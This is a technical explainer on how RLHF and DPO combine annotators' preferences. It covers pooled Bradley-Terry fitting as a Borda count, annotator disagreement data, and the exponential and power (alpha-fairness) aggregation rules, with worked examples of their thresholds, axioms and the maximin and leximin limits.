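# Combining annotators' preferences in model training: averages, alpha-fairness and the protection of the worst-off

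## How preference training combines many people's judgments

Preference aggregation is the step in language model training that combines many people's judgments of a model's answers into a single training signal. A developer hires people, called annotators or labelers, shows them a model's answers, and asks which they prefer. Annotators often disagree, but training produces one model with one set of behaviors. Some rule therefore determines how much each annotator's preference counts, whether or not anyone chose that rule.

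Researchers in voting theory and welfare economics have long studied rules of this kind. The plain average counts equal gains to different people equally. The minimum depends only on whoever fares worst. Alpha-fairness, as network engineers call it, is a family of rules that range from the average towards the minimum as one number is adjusted. Leximin refines the minimum by comparing the second-worst-off when the worst-off tie. All these rules need a separate score for each person or group, which standard training does not produce because it combines people's judgments earlier, while fitting their comparisons.

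### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors judging the outputs. RLHF has three steps.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate those answers. The resulting model later serves as the reference model, and further training should not move the model too far from it.

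Then comes the reward model. For each prompt a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, and every ranking breaks up into pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. A second network takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. What links these numbers to people's choices is an assumption, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

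If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. The reward model is fitted by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the result.

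In the last step the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the model towards answers that score well. Seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, the model goes by the name of policy, and training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Developers want this penalty because the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it trained on. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, a reward lead of one unit multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in their survey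 of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that a slight distortion in how the rewards combine people's preferences can become a large one in what the model writes.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges that formula to train the policy directly on the comparisons, without an explicit reward model. The method keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it combines annotators in much the same way.

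### Pooling is already a rule

In the standard set-up, each comparison record contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not the identity of the person who chose. Fitting one reward model to these records pools different people's judgments, which looks like a statistical step with no ethical content.

When annotators fall into groups with different preferences, the target of the fit is the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024, *MaxMin-RLHF*). Suppose one group supplied 80% of the comparisons and prefers y₁ to y₂ nine times in ten, while another supplied 20% and prefers y₁ one time in ten. The pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A group's share of the feedback need not match its share of the public. A group that makes up 5% of users but labels 40% of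 the pairs has a weight of 40%.

This also differs from averaging rewards. A probability of 0.74 corresponds to a reward lead of about 1.05 for y₁. Fitting the two groups separately gives leads of 2.20 and −2.20, whose weighted average is 1.32. The logistic curve flattens at its ends, so strong preferences have less influence when probabilities are averaged than when rewards are.

With only two answers, a reward model can always match the averaged probability. With three or more, it may be unable to, because Bradley-Terry requires the first answer's lead over the third to equal its lead over the second plus the second's lead over the third, and averaged probabilities need not meet this requirement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that pooled reward learning in this setting ranks answers by their Borda count.

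The Borda count is a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in eighteenth-century France. Here an answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. At the best fit, no small change to any one answer's reward can improve the fit, which implies that the answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, or Borda score. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average win rate, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from the candidate answers, and a reward for each answer that can vary freely. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

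Borda can differ from majority rule in odd ways. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer X to answer Y and 40% prefer Y. If these are the only two answers, X gets the higher reward. But if we add Z, a clumsier paraphrase of Y that everybody ranks just below Y, then Y gets a higher reward than X, even though 60% of annotators still prefer X.

| Answer | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average win rate | Majority contests won |
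|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 2 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Y now ranks first, though nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. This matters more for language models than for elections, because a model asked for several answers will readily produce the same one in several wordings. Halpern and colleagues treat this sensitivity to near-copies as a basic defect of the standard method, and review a fix that gives less weight to answers with many others close to them. Someone still has to decide when two answers count as close.

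The last column of the table shows the effect of a common preprocessing step. When several people have judged the same pair, developers often replace their votes with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward model. The model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule in voting theory), which changes the winner back to X.

Pooled training also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions and learns from the feedback of its mostly well-off customers. It could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the students are well-off and lose 1 unit of usefulness when the chatbot mentions the grant, while 20% are poor and gain 10. Mentioning it then benefits students by 1.2 units on average. But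 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning it, so pooled training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

According to a formula in the same paper, if every person always picks the answer they like better, an answer's Borda score is the average of its percentile in each person's own distribution of rewards. Pooling therefore puts everyone on the same scale, from their least favourite answer to their favourite. A person with a mild taste in formatting fills that range as fully as a person who needs the grant to afford college. The paper does not conclude that intensity should always count in full, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

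When people's departures from the average reward are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, pooling their preferences ranks answers in the same order as average reward. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because the departures are large for one answer and fall on one group. How often real data come close to meeting it is an empirical question. In one controlled setting, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* reports a gap of 15.9 percentage points in alignment accuracy between the best- and worst-aligned groups.

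The Borda result is also an imperfect guide to working systems, because it assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model uses one set of parameters to score every answer to every prompt, so a change that improves the fit in one place moves scores elsewhere. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that, for rewards linear in fixed features, the best fit can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers, which Borda would never do. The theorem therefore describes what pooling tends towards under ideal conditions, and an actual reward model may differ from it.

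### A compromise that pooling hides

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show what information is lost when annotators' names are removed. Half the people give three possible answers, A, B and C, rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half give them 0, 1/2 and 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward to one half | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Reward to the other half | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
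| Pooled win rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average reward | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lowest reward | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Product of rewards | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

When annotators compare A with C, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the people who like A choose it about 73% of the time and the others about 27%, which averages to exactly 50%. Every other pair also averages to 50%. The pooled choices are therefore coin flips, just as they would be if nobody had a preference, and the best fit gives all three answers equal reward. In theory, the policy then stays the same as the reference model. In practice, as Zhong and colleagues note, chance variation in a finite sample or an arbitrary tie-break may tip the choice to A or C, which leaves half the people with nothing.

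If developers record who made each comparison and fit a separate reward function for each half of the annotators, they can see that B gives both halves a reward of 1/2. But all three answers still tie on the plain average, even when both reward functions are known exactly. B wins only under a rule that is sensitive to how the rewards are spread, such as maximizing the lowest reward or the product of the rewards. Someone therefore still has to decide that they want a compromise, even after the separate reward functions have shown which answer is one.

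### When disagreement is error, and when it is not

None of this would matter much if annotators disagreed only because they made mistakes. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer, 2012) sets out the view that there is a correct outcome, that each vote is a noisy perception of it, and that a voting rule estimates it from the votes. If there are two options, and voters are independent and have the same better-than-even chance of being right, the best estimate is the majority's choice; *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives the derivation. It therefore makes statistical sense to disregard the minority's votes in this case. For example, if each of eleven annotators has a 70% chance of spotting which of two proofs contains the mistake, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

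Suppose instead that 70% of people want short answers and 30% want long ones. Hiring more annotators will only measure the split more precisely, because there is no correct length for the majority to discover and the 30% are not mistaken. Someone has to choose a rule for combining the two preferences or serve the two groups differently.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, under a definition that excludes cases where everyone was close to indifferent. The researchers then sorted samples of the disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Differences over how long an answer should be played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the answers, which some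 annotators may have missed or weighed differently, played a part in 14% and 24% respectively. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences. That seems right on their evidence, but a good deal of it concerns bullet points and word counts, where overriding a minority matters little morally. Annotators also disagreed about when a model should refuse a request, and those disagreements are harder to dismiss.

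They also checked how reward models score pairs where annotators split, on which the favoured answer should ideally have only a narrow lead. The models gave it a lead about as large as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when training used every individual label and not just the majority's.

A split vote has other possible causes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some responses don't reflect a stable preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and will answer differently a few months later. Two annotators may also interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive, and so answer different questions. In the paper's experiments, dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness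 for 18.6% of prompts. This is a warning both for those who want to protect minorities and for those who want to average them away, since a rule that gives extra weight to an outlying annotator gives extra weight to noise if noise is what made the annotator an outlier.

Telling these cases apart takes more data than most projects collect. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of how annotators distinguish hateful posts from merely offensive ones, had three judgments for each post. The study acknowledges that it cannot separate a real difference of threshold from a slip, because a two-to-one split could mean that one person misread the post. Asking the same person the same question again would help with slips but not with the two readings of "helpful", since an annotator can consistently answer the wrong question.

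### What developers have published about it

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reports that its labelling contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, only one person labelled most comparisons, so the data could not show where the contractors would have disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that aligning a model to the average labeller may be undesirable where people disagree. They suggested, but did not implement, giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text affects that group disproportionately.

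Most of the evidence on more recent practice is second-hand. A June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, who are outside researchers, states that many prominent deployments deliberately reduce split votes to the majority's choice and treat the rest as noise. HelpSteer2, a public dataset from NVIDIA, is more direct evidence. Its original release left out the pairs with high disagreement and gave only combined labels for the others. MultiPref was also first released with combined labels only. Zhang and colleagues, who include researchers at NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI, later published the individual annotations for both datasets, with help from the people who had built them.

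## Rules between the average and the minimum

When a developer has a separate reward function for each annotator, every candidate answer gets one reward per annotator. Training needs a single number, so the developer has to combine these rewards. The developer can use their average, their minimum, or a formula from one of two families that lie between the two. Each family has one adjustable parameter, which sets how much extra weight the worst-off annotator gets.

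Suppose three annotators give three answers the fictional scores below, and assume for now that a 4 means the same thing whoever gives it.

| Answer | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Average | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 81 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 | 3 | 48 |

A has the highest average but is worthless to annotator 1. Moving from A to B gives annotator 1 three points and takes six from annotator 2. Moving from B to C gives annotator 2 one point and takes five from annotator 3. The first move raises the minimum, and the second leaves it unchanged. Someone might reasonably accept the first trade but not the second, and with either family of rules a developer can choose how far to go with such trades.

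### The exponential rule

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine the rewards r₁ to r_N of N annotators with the formula

Agg(r) = (1/α) × log[ (1/N) × Σ exp(α rᵢ) ]

and use the plain average when α is 0. If everyone has the same reward, the formula returns that reward. Its value for an unequal list is therefore the score that would be just as good if everybody had it. At α = −0.3, answer A is worth 3.24 on this reading, B is worth 4.09 and C is worth 3.63.

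When α is negative, exp(α r) shrinks quickly as r rises, so the low rewards contribute most to the sum. As α approaches negative infinity, the value approaches the lowest reward. When α is positive, the high rewards contribute most, and the value approaches the highest reward as α grows.

To find where the choice switches from A to B, let x = exp(3α). The exponentials add up to 1 + 2x³ for A and 2x + x³ for B, and when α is negative, the option with the smaller sum is chosen. B is therefore chosen over A when 2x < 1 + x³. Since x is below 1 for negative α, this requires x < 0.618, or α below about −0.16. The same method gives a switch from B to C near α = −0.68.

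These thresholds depend on the units. If the annotators had scored out of 1 instead of 10, every score would be a tenth as large and the switches would come at −1.6 and −6.8, because α enters the formula only through the product α × r. At α = −1, the rule chooses C with the original scores and A with the same scores divided by 10, so readers can't interpret a reported α without knowing the scale of the rewards.

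Park and colleagues also give a version without the logarithm, (1/(Nα)) × Σ(exp(α rᵢ) − 1), and treat the two as equivalent because they lead to the same optimal policy. This holds if the policy simply gives the top-ranked answer, but not under the usual KL penalty, where the size of a lead also matters. At α = −0.3, B leads A by 0.85 with the logarithm and by 0.28 without it. With β at 0.1, these leads multiply B's odds against A by about 4,700 and about 17, respectively. Adding 10 to every score does not change the lead with the logarithm, but cuts the lead without it to a twentieth of its size. Since the zero of a fitted reward model is arbitrary, the logarithm is worth keeping.

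Ordinary pooling matches one of the rules in this family. In the earlier example, two groups preferred y₁ with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and supplied 80% and 20% of the comparisons. If each group's rewards are shifted so that exp(reward) sums to one over the two answers, and the groups are weighted by their shares, the exponential rule at α = 1 averages their probabilities. It gives y₁ a lead of log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, the same as pooling. At α = 0 the lead is 1.32, the weighted average of the two groups' leads. Park and colleagues present a general theorem that links combining rewards to combining probabilities.

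### The power rule

The older family comes from the study of income. For positive utilities u₁ to u_N it maximises

Σ uᵢ^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)

with Σ log uᵢ in its place when ρ is 1. The economist Anthony Atkinson used it in 1970 to measure inequality, and Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas a year earlier. Atkinson's measure, as *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains, compares average income with the income that would yield the same social welfare if everyone received it. At ρ = 1/2, answer A has an average of 6 but is only as good as a 4 for everybody, so by this measure inequality wipes out a third of its value. The parameter stands for the judge's aversion to inequality, and Atkinson modelled it on the one that economists use for aversion to risk.

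Network engineers use the same formula to share out internet capacity. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, consider a network of two links in a row, which we can suppose have a capacity of 1 each. One connection crosses both links, and each link also carries a connection of its own. Each unit given to the long connection takes a unit from both of the others, so maximising total traffic gives the long connection nothing. Setting ρ = 1 gives it 1/3, ρ = 2 gives it about 0.41, and very large ρ brings it close to 1/2, level with the others. Total traffic falls from 2 towards 1.5 as the long connection's share grows. Mo and Walrand call it a matter of controversy which allocation is fair, since equal rates let the long connection use more of the network than the others.

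The power rule ranks options by their average at ρ = 0 and by the product of their utilities at ρ = 1. John Nash proposed maximising this product in bargaining problems, where a utility is a party's gain over what it would get if talks failed. Engineers call the ρ = 1 rule proportional fairness. For the three answers, B overtakes A at ρ of about 0.37 and C overtakes B at about 3.07, so B has the largest Nash product. Multiplying every score by the same number changes neither threshold.

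In the next table, each entry is the common score that would be as good as the actual list.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 9 | 9 | 4 | A and B tie |
| Exponential, α = 1 | 8.59 | 7.91 | 3.76 | A |
| Average (α = 0 or ρ = 0) | 6 | 5 | 3.67 | A |
| Power, ρ = 1/2 | 4 | 4.64 | 3.65 | B |
| Exponential, α = −0.3 | 3.24 | 4.09 | 3.63 | B |
| Nash product (ρ = 1) | 0 | 4.33 | 3.63 | B |
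| Exponential, α = −1 | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.55 | C |
| Power, ρ = 4 | 0 | 3.41 | 3.53 | C |
| Minimum | 0 | 3 | 3 | B and C tie |

Changing the unit of the scores doesn't affect which option the power rule picks, but moving their zero can. Adding 10 to every score makes the products 3,610 for A, 3,211 for B and 2,548 for C, so the Nash rule now picks A. A beats B whenever the amount added is more than 3. This is awkward for rewards fitted to comparisons, because such rewards have no natural zero.

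One remedy, which Park and colleagues credit to Zhong and colleagues, is to measure each annotator's gain from their own lowest reward. With only these three candidates the remedy fails, because A is the worst answer for annotator 1, B for annotator 2 and C for annotator 3, so all three products are zero. A baseline from outside the candidate set, such as each annotator's average reward under the reference model, could avoid that tie. But the product makes no sense for an answer that leaves any annotator below the baseline, so a developer would have to exclude such answers or treat them separately.

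The symbol α has three meanings across these sources. Engineers use it for the number written here as ρ, hence the name alpha-fairness. Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010) interpret the engineers' maxim "larger α is more fair" in *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*. In the exponential rule, by contrast, a larger α favours the best-off. In their appendix, Park and colleagues use α for the exponent in the power rule, so it equals 1 − ρ.

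| Parameter | Average | Nash product | Towards the minimum | Towards the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential rule, α | 0 | not in the family | α → −∞ | α → +∞ |
| Power rule, ρ (the engineers' α) | 0 | 1 | ρ → +∞ | ρ → −∞ |
| Power rule, exponent α | 1 | 0 | α → −∞ | α → +∞ |

Engineers normally restrict their α to zero or more, which rules out the last column. The power rule also has several names. *Fair Resource Allocation in Optical Networks under Tidal Traffic* (2020) calls it a constant elasticity welfare function, and other authors call it isoelastic.

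A fairness formula in an RLHF paper may have nothing to do with disagreement between annotators. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a related formula from Lan and colleagues to the reward margins between preferred and rejected answers across training examples. The aim is to stop a reward model from favouring, say, long answers or one category of prompt. Evening out those margins does not protect an annotator whom everyone else outvotes.

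### How much each annotator counts at the margin

Suppose a small change to an answer raises annotator i's reward slightly. Differentiating the exponential rule shows how much its value rises per unit of that gain. The derivative of the logarithm puts the whole sum in the denominator, the derivative of exp(α rᵢ) brings down a factor of α, and this cancels the 1/α in front:

weight of annotator i = exp(α rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(α rⱼ)

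The weights sum to one. For answer A, with scores of 0, 9 and 9, they are as follows.

| α | Annotator 1 | Annotators 2 and 3, each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 48% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| −0.16 | 68% | 16% |
| −0.3 | 88% | 6% |
| −0.68 | 99.6% | 0.2% |

At the value of α where C overtakes B, annotators 2 and 3 have almost no influence on small changes to A. But the weights depend on each answer's scores. C's scores are close together, so annotator 1's weight for C at α = −0.3 is only 40%.

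Under the exponential rule, the ratio between two people's weights is exp(α(rᵢ − rⱼ)), so it depends only on the difference between their rewards. At α = −0.3, someone with a reward of 3 counts about six times as much as someone with 9, and the ratio is the same for rewards of 103 and 109. Under the power rule, the ratio is (uⱼ/uᵢ)^ρ. At ρ = 1, someone at 3 counts three times as much as someone at 9, but someone at 103 counts only 6% more than someone at 109. The power rule seems more sensible for incomes, since six dollars matter less to the rich. The better choice for a reward model's output is less clear, because a reward of 103 may be the same as a reward of 3 measured from a different zero.

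Marginal weights describe small changes. Large changes can be described by how much one person may lose in exchange for an unlimited gain to another. If two annotators start with equal rewards, then under the exponential rule with negative α, the most one can lose is log 2 divided by the size of α, because the gainer's term can fall no further than zero. That is 2.3 points at α = −0.3 and 0.7 points at α = −1. Under the power rule with ρ above 1, the limit is a proportion of the starting utility, and at ρ = 2 the loser always keeps at least half. At ρ = 1 or below there is no limit, so a large enough gain to one person can justify bringing the other's utility arbitrarily close to zero. These limits are probably easier to judge than the exponent alone.

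Concentrating the weight also increases statistical error, because averaging cancels some of the error in the estimated rewards. If each of the three estimates has an independent error of typical size 1, their average has an error of about 0.58. At α = −0.3, the value of A has an error of about 0.89 because it depends almost entirely on the estimate for annotator 1. Park and colleagues prove a bound on the trained policy's shortfall that shrinks as each annotator supplies more comparisons and includes a constant that depends on α.

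### Why shifts lead to one family and rescaling to the other

The two formulas are much less arbitrary than they may look if we accept four conditions set out in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004), a survey of this branch of welfare economics. Monotonicity means that an option is better if somebody gains and nobody loses. Symmetry means that swapping two people's rewards makes no difference. Continuity means that the ranking doesn't jump suddenly when rewards change slightly. Independence of unconcerned agents means that if some people do equally well under two options, how well they do doesn't affect the choice between those options. For example, annotator 1 gets 3 from both B and C, so the choice between B and C should stay the same if both of those 3s became 5s.

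With at least three people, independence and the other conditions together imply that a rule must rank options by a sum g(r₁) + … + g(r_N), where g is some increasing function still to be determined. Its slope g′(r) is the weight the rule gives to a small gain for a person at level r.

Now require that adding the same constant c to everybody's reward never changes the ranking. The rate at which one person's gain makes up for another's loss then cannot change either:

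g′(x + c) / g′(y + c) = g′(x) / g′(y)

The smooth functions that satisfy this for every x, y and c have slopes proportional to exp(αx). Adding up the resulting terms gives the exponential rule, or the average when α is 0. If multiplying every utility by the same positive number must never change the ranking, the slope must instead be proportional to x^(−ρ), which gives the power rule for positive utilities. The two rules are the same rule on different scales. Applying the power rule to exp(r) gives the exponential rule with α = 1 − ρ, and adding a constant to r multiplies exp(r) by a positive number.

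Neither argument yet favours the worst-off. Favouring them requires the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which moving some reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided the two don't change places. The principle requires the weight to fall as the reward rises, so α must be negative or ρ positive. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) points out that the power rule satisfies the principle because (uⱼ/uᵢ)^ρ exceeds 1 whenever person i has less than person j. It also notes that the axiomatic case for ρ = 1 rests on a much stronger assumption, that utilities are not comparable between people. With ρ = 1, multiplying only annotator 1's scores by 10 makes every Nash product ten times larger and leaves the ranking unchanged, a property that other values of ρ lack.

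Blackorby and Bossert's theorem for rescaling also covers negative utilities, where a rule that favors equality among positive utilities favors inequality instead. Logarithms and negative powers diverge at zero, so only values of ρ below 1 are allowed, and below zero the formula becomes −β(−u)^(1−ρ), with β a positive constant. At ρ = 1/2 and β = 1, the pair (−8, 0) scores −2.83 and the pair (−4, −4) scores −4, so the rule ranks putting the whole loss on one person above sharing it equally. Reward models often produce negative numbers, so anyone applying a power rule to their raw output should check for this problem.

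If the other four conditions stay, only the average satisfies both kinds of invariance. So a rule of this kind that lies strictly between the average and the minimum needs either a meaningful unit or a meaningful zero. A developer who has neither can give up independence and weight people by rank. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the lowest, middle and highest scores, B gets 3.6, C gets 3.3 and A gets 2.7, and shifting or rescaling all the scores together doesn't change that order. But if annotator 1 gave both B and C a 5 instead of a 3, B would get 4.0 and C would get 4.1, so an annotator who scores the two equally would have reversed their order. Economists call these rules generalised Gini functions, and Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work that uses them in reinforcement learning.

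### Testing the axioms as printed

In an appendix, Park and colleagues list six axioms: the five conditions above and invariance to shifts. They state that only the exponential rule and its increasing transformations satisfy all six, but the list as printed doesn't support this claim.

The exponential rule violates the shift axiom as stated, because the axiom lets the added constant differ from person to person. For example, with two people and α = −1, the pair (1, 1) has a value of 1 and ranks above (0, 3), which has a value of 0.64. Adding 5 to the first person's reward in both pairs reverses the order, since (6, 1) has a value of 1.69 and (5, 3) has a value of 3.57. In Blackorby and Bossert's version, everybody receives the same constant, and the exponential rule satisfies the axiom with that correction.

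The transfer axiom is also misstated. It should hold the sum of two people's rewards fixed while the gap narrows, but the printed equation holds the gap fixed. Read literally, it ranks (−1, 1) above (0, 2), which contradicts monotonicity because both people are worse off. Even when corrected, the axiom holds only for negative α. At α = 0, (1, 1) and (0, 2) tie, although the axiom requires (1, 1) to rank strictly higher. At α = 1, (0, 2) ranks higher, with a value of 1.43 compared with 1 for (1, 1).

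Correcting the transfer axiom alone would still leave a contradiction. By that axiom, (1, 1) is better than (0, 2). If the ranking must stay the same when each person's rewards shift by a different amount, we can subtract 1 from the second person's reward in both pairs, so (1, 0) must be better than (0, 1). But symmetry makes those two equally good, so no rule can satisfy all three conditions.

Blackorby and Bossert's own theorem has a smaller gap. They define the exponential family to include only rules that favour the worst-off, but ranking options by the sum of exp(rᵢ), which favours the best-off, also meets every condition they list. Adding the transfer principle excludes this rule, but it also excludes the average.

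Most of these errors are easy to repair, but the one about shifting scores matters in practice. If a developer fits a separate Bradley-Terry model for each annotator, each model has its own arbitrary zero. At α = −0.3, the original scores favour B, but adding 5 to all of annotator 1's scores makes A win without changing any of that person's preferences. Park and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing each reward as a linear function of shared features, with no constant term. This fixes every annotator's zero by convention, so which annotator counts as worst-off depends on that convention.

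## Maximin, leximin and the limit of the family

As α falls, the exponential rule switches from B to C near −0.68 and never switches back. But the value it gives each answer approaches that answer's lowest reward, which is 3 for both B and C. This suggests that they should tie in the limit. Whether they do depends on whether we take the limit to be maximin or leximin.

Maximin ranks options only by their lowest reward. Leximin sorts each option's rewards from lowest to highest and compares the lists place by place, as in alphabetical order. The option with the higher reward at the first place where the lists differ is better, and two options are equally good only if their sorted lists are identical. *A characterization of maximin* (Bosmans and Ooghe, 2013) defines both rules this way.

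Sorted from lowest to highest, the values are 3, 3, 9 for B and 3, 4, 4 for C. Under maximin, B and C tie because their lowest values are both 3. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest values, so C ranks higher with 4 against 3, despite B's five-point lead in the third place.

### What maximin ignores

A fourth answer, D, gives all three annotators a 3. B gives annotator 3 six points more than D does without lowering anyone else's score, but maximin rates the two equally. A developer who follows maximin could therefore choose D, which is worse for someone and better for no one. Maximin is guaranteed to rate an improved answer higher only if everybody gains.

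Leximin always ranks B above D. If one person's reward rises and nobody's falls, no entry in the ordered list can fall and at least one must rise, so the first entry that differs is higher after the change. This property is called monotonicity, or strong Pareto in economics.

With the usual KL penalty, training would break maximin's ties in favour of whichever policy is closest to the reference model. Once training can do no more for the worst-off annotator, the other annotators' outcomes would depend on the reference model's behaviour.

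Maximin also violates the independence condition from the previous section. If annotator 1 gave both B and C a 5 instead of a 3, the lowest rewards would be 3 for B and 4 for C, so maximin would rank C above B instead of tying them.

### Two senses of the limit

Let m be the lowest of N rewards and let α be negative. The largest of the terms exp(α rᵢ) is exp(αm), so their average lies between exp(αm)/N and exp(αm). Taking logarithms and dividing by α gives

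m ≤ Agg(r) ≤ m + log(N)/|α|

The value of the exponential rule therefore tends to the minimum score as α goes to −∞. With three annotators and α = −1, it exceeds the minimum by at most 1.10, and answer A, with scores of 0, 9 and 9, comes very close to that bound. With a thousand annotators, α has to be about −70 to guarantee a value within 0.1 of the minimum.

The rankings have a different limit. Take two options, u and v, whose ordered lists first differ at place k, where u is higher by a gap g. For negative α, the option with the smaller sum of exponentials wins. The first k − 1 terms are the same in both sums and cancel. That leaves N − k + 1 terms in u's sum, none larger than exp(α u₍ₖ₎), where u₍ₖ₎ is the reward at place k. What remains of v's sum is at least exp(α v₍ₖ₎). So u is sure to win if

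(N − k + 1) × exp(−|α| g) ≤ 1, which means |α| ≥ log(N − k + 1) / g

Equality is enough because v's sum has further positive terms whenever k is less than N. If the lists differ only at the last place, any negative α works. So for any two lists that aren't rearrangements of each other, the exponential rule agrees with leximin once α is negative enough.

For B and C, k is 2 and g is 1, so the formula guarantees agreement when α is at or below −0.69, close to the actual switch at −0.68. For A and B, it guarantees agreement only at or below −0.37, although B already wins once α falls to −0.16. We can't tighten the guarantee without knowing more about the lists, because in the worst case the rejected option gives everyone above place k an enormous reward.

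*Comparing Degrees of Inequality Aversion* (Bosmans, 2005) credits the limit result for the power rule as ρ grows to *A note on extreme inequality aversion* (Hammond, 1975). The exponential version follows because the exponential rule is the power rule applied to exp(r).

Park and colleagues state that the exponential rule tends to the minimum, and then call the same limit "Leximin-based". Both descriptions can be defended. We get maximin if we take the limit of each option's value before comparing the options, but leximin if we compare the options at each α and keep the ranking that persists as α approaches its limit.

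The difference affects training because C's lead over B shrinks, even though C still wins. The last column of this table shows the factor by which that lead multiplies the odds of C over B in the optimal policy when β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1.

| α | Value of B | Value of C | C's lead | Multiplier on C's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.404 | 3.547 | 0.143 | 4.2 |
| −2 | 3.203 | 3.430 | 0.227 | 9.7 |
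| −10 | 3.041 | 3.110 | 0.069 | 2.0 |
| −100 | 3.004 | 3.011 | 0.007 | 1.07 |

The preference for C is strongest near α = −2 and weakens as α becomes more negative. In the limit, the odds between B and C return to those of the reference model, as they would under maximin. A developer therefore can't get leximin's choice by making α more negative with β fixed. For C to win outright, β would have to shrink faster than 1/|α|.

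### Why no reward function reproduces leximin

However negative α is, the exponential rule can disagree with leximin when the lowest scores of two options are close enough. At α = −1, the rule gives two annotators' scores of (0, 10) a value of 0.69, so it ranks them above (0.5, 0.5), which has a value of 0.5 but which leximin prefers. At α = −100, it still ranks (0, 10) above (0.005, 0.005).

If different scores always differ by at least some amount d, then α = −log(N)/d reproduces leximin's ranking exactly for every pair of score lists from N annotators. With three annotators and whole-number scores, α = −1.1 is enough. With 100 annotators and scores to two decimal places, α has to be about −461, and rounding becomes a problem. In double-precision arithmetic, if the lowest score contributes 1 to the sum, any score more than about 0.08 above it contributes too little to change the stored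 total. Two answers that have the same lowest score and differ only in scores above that range would come out equal, as they do under maximin.

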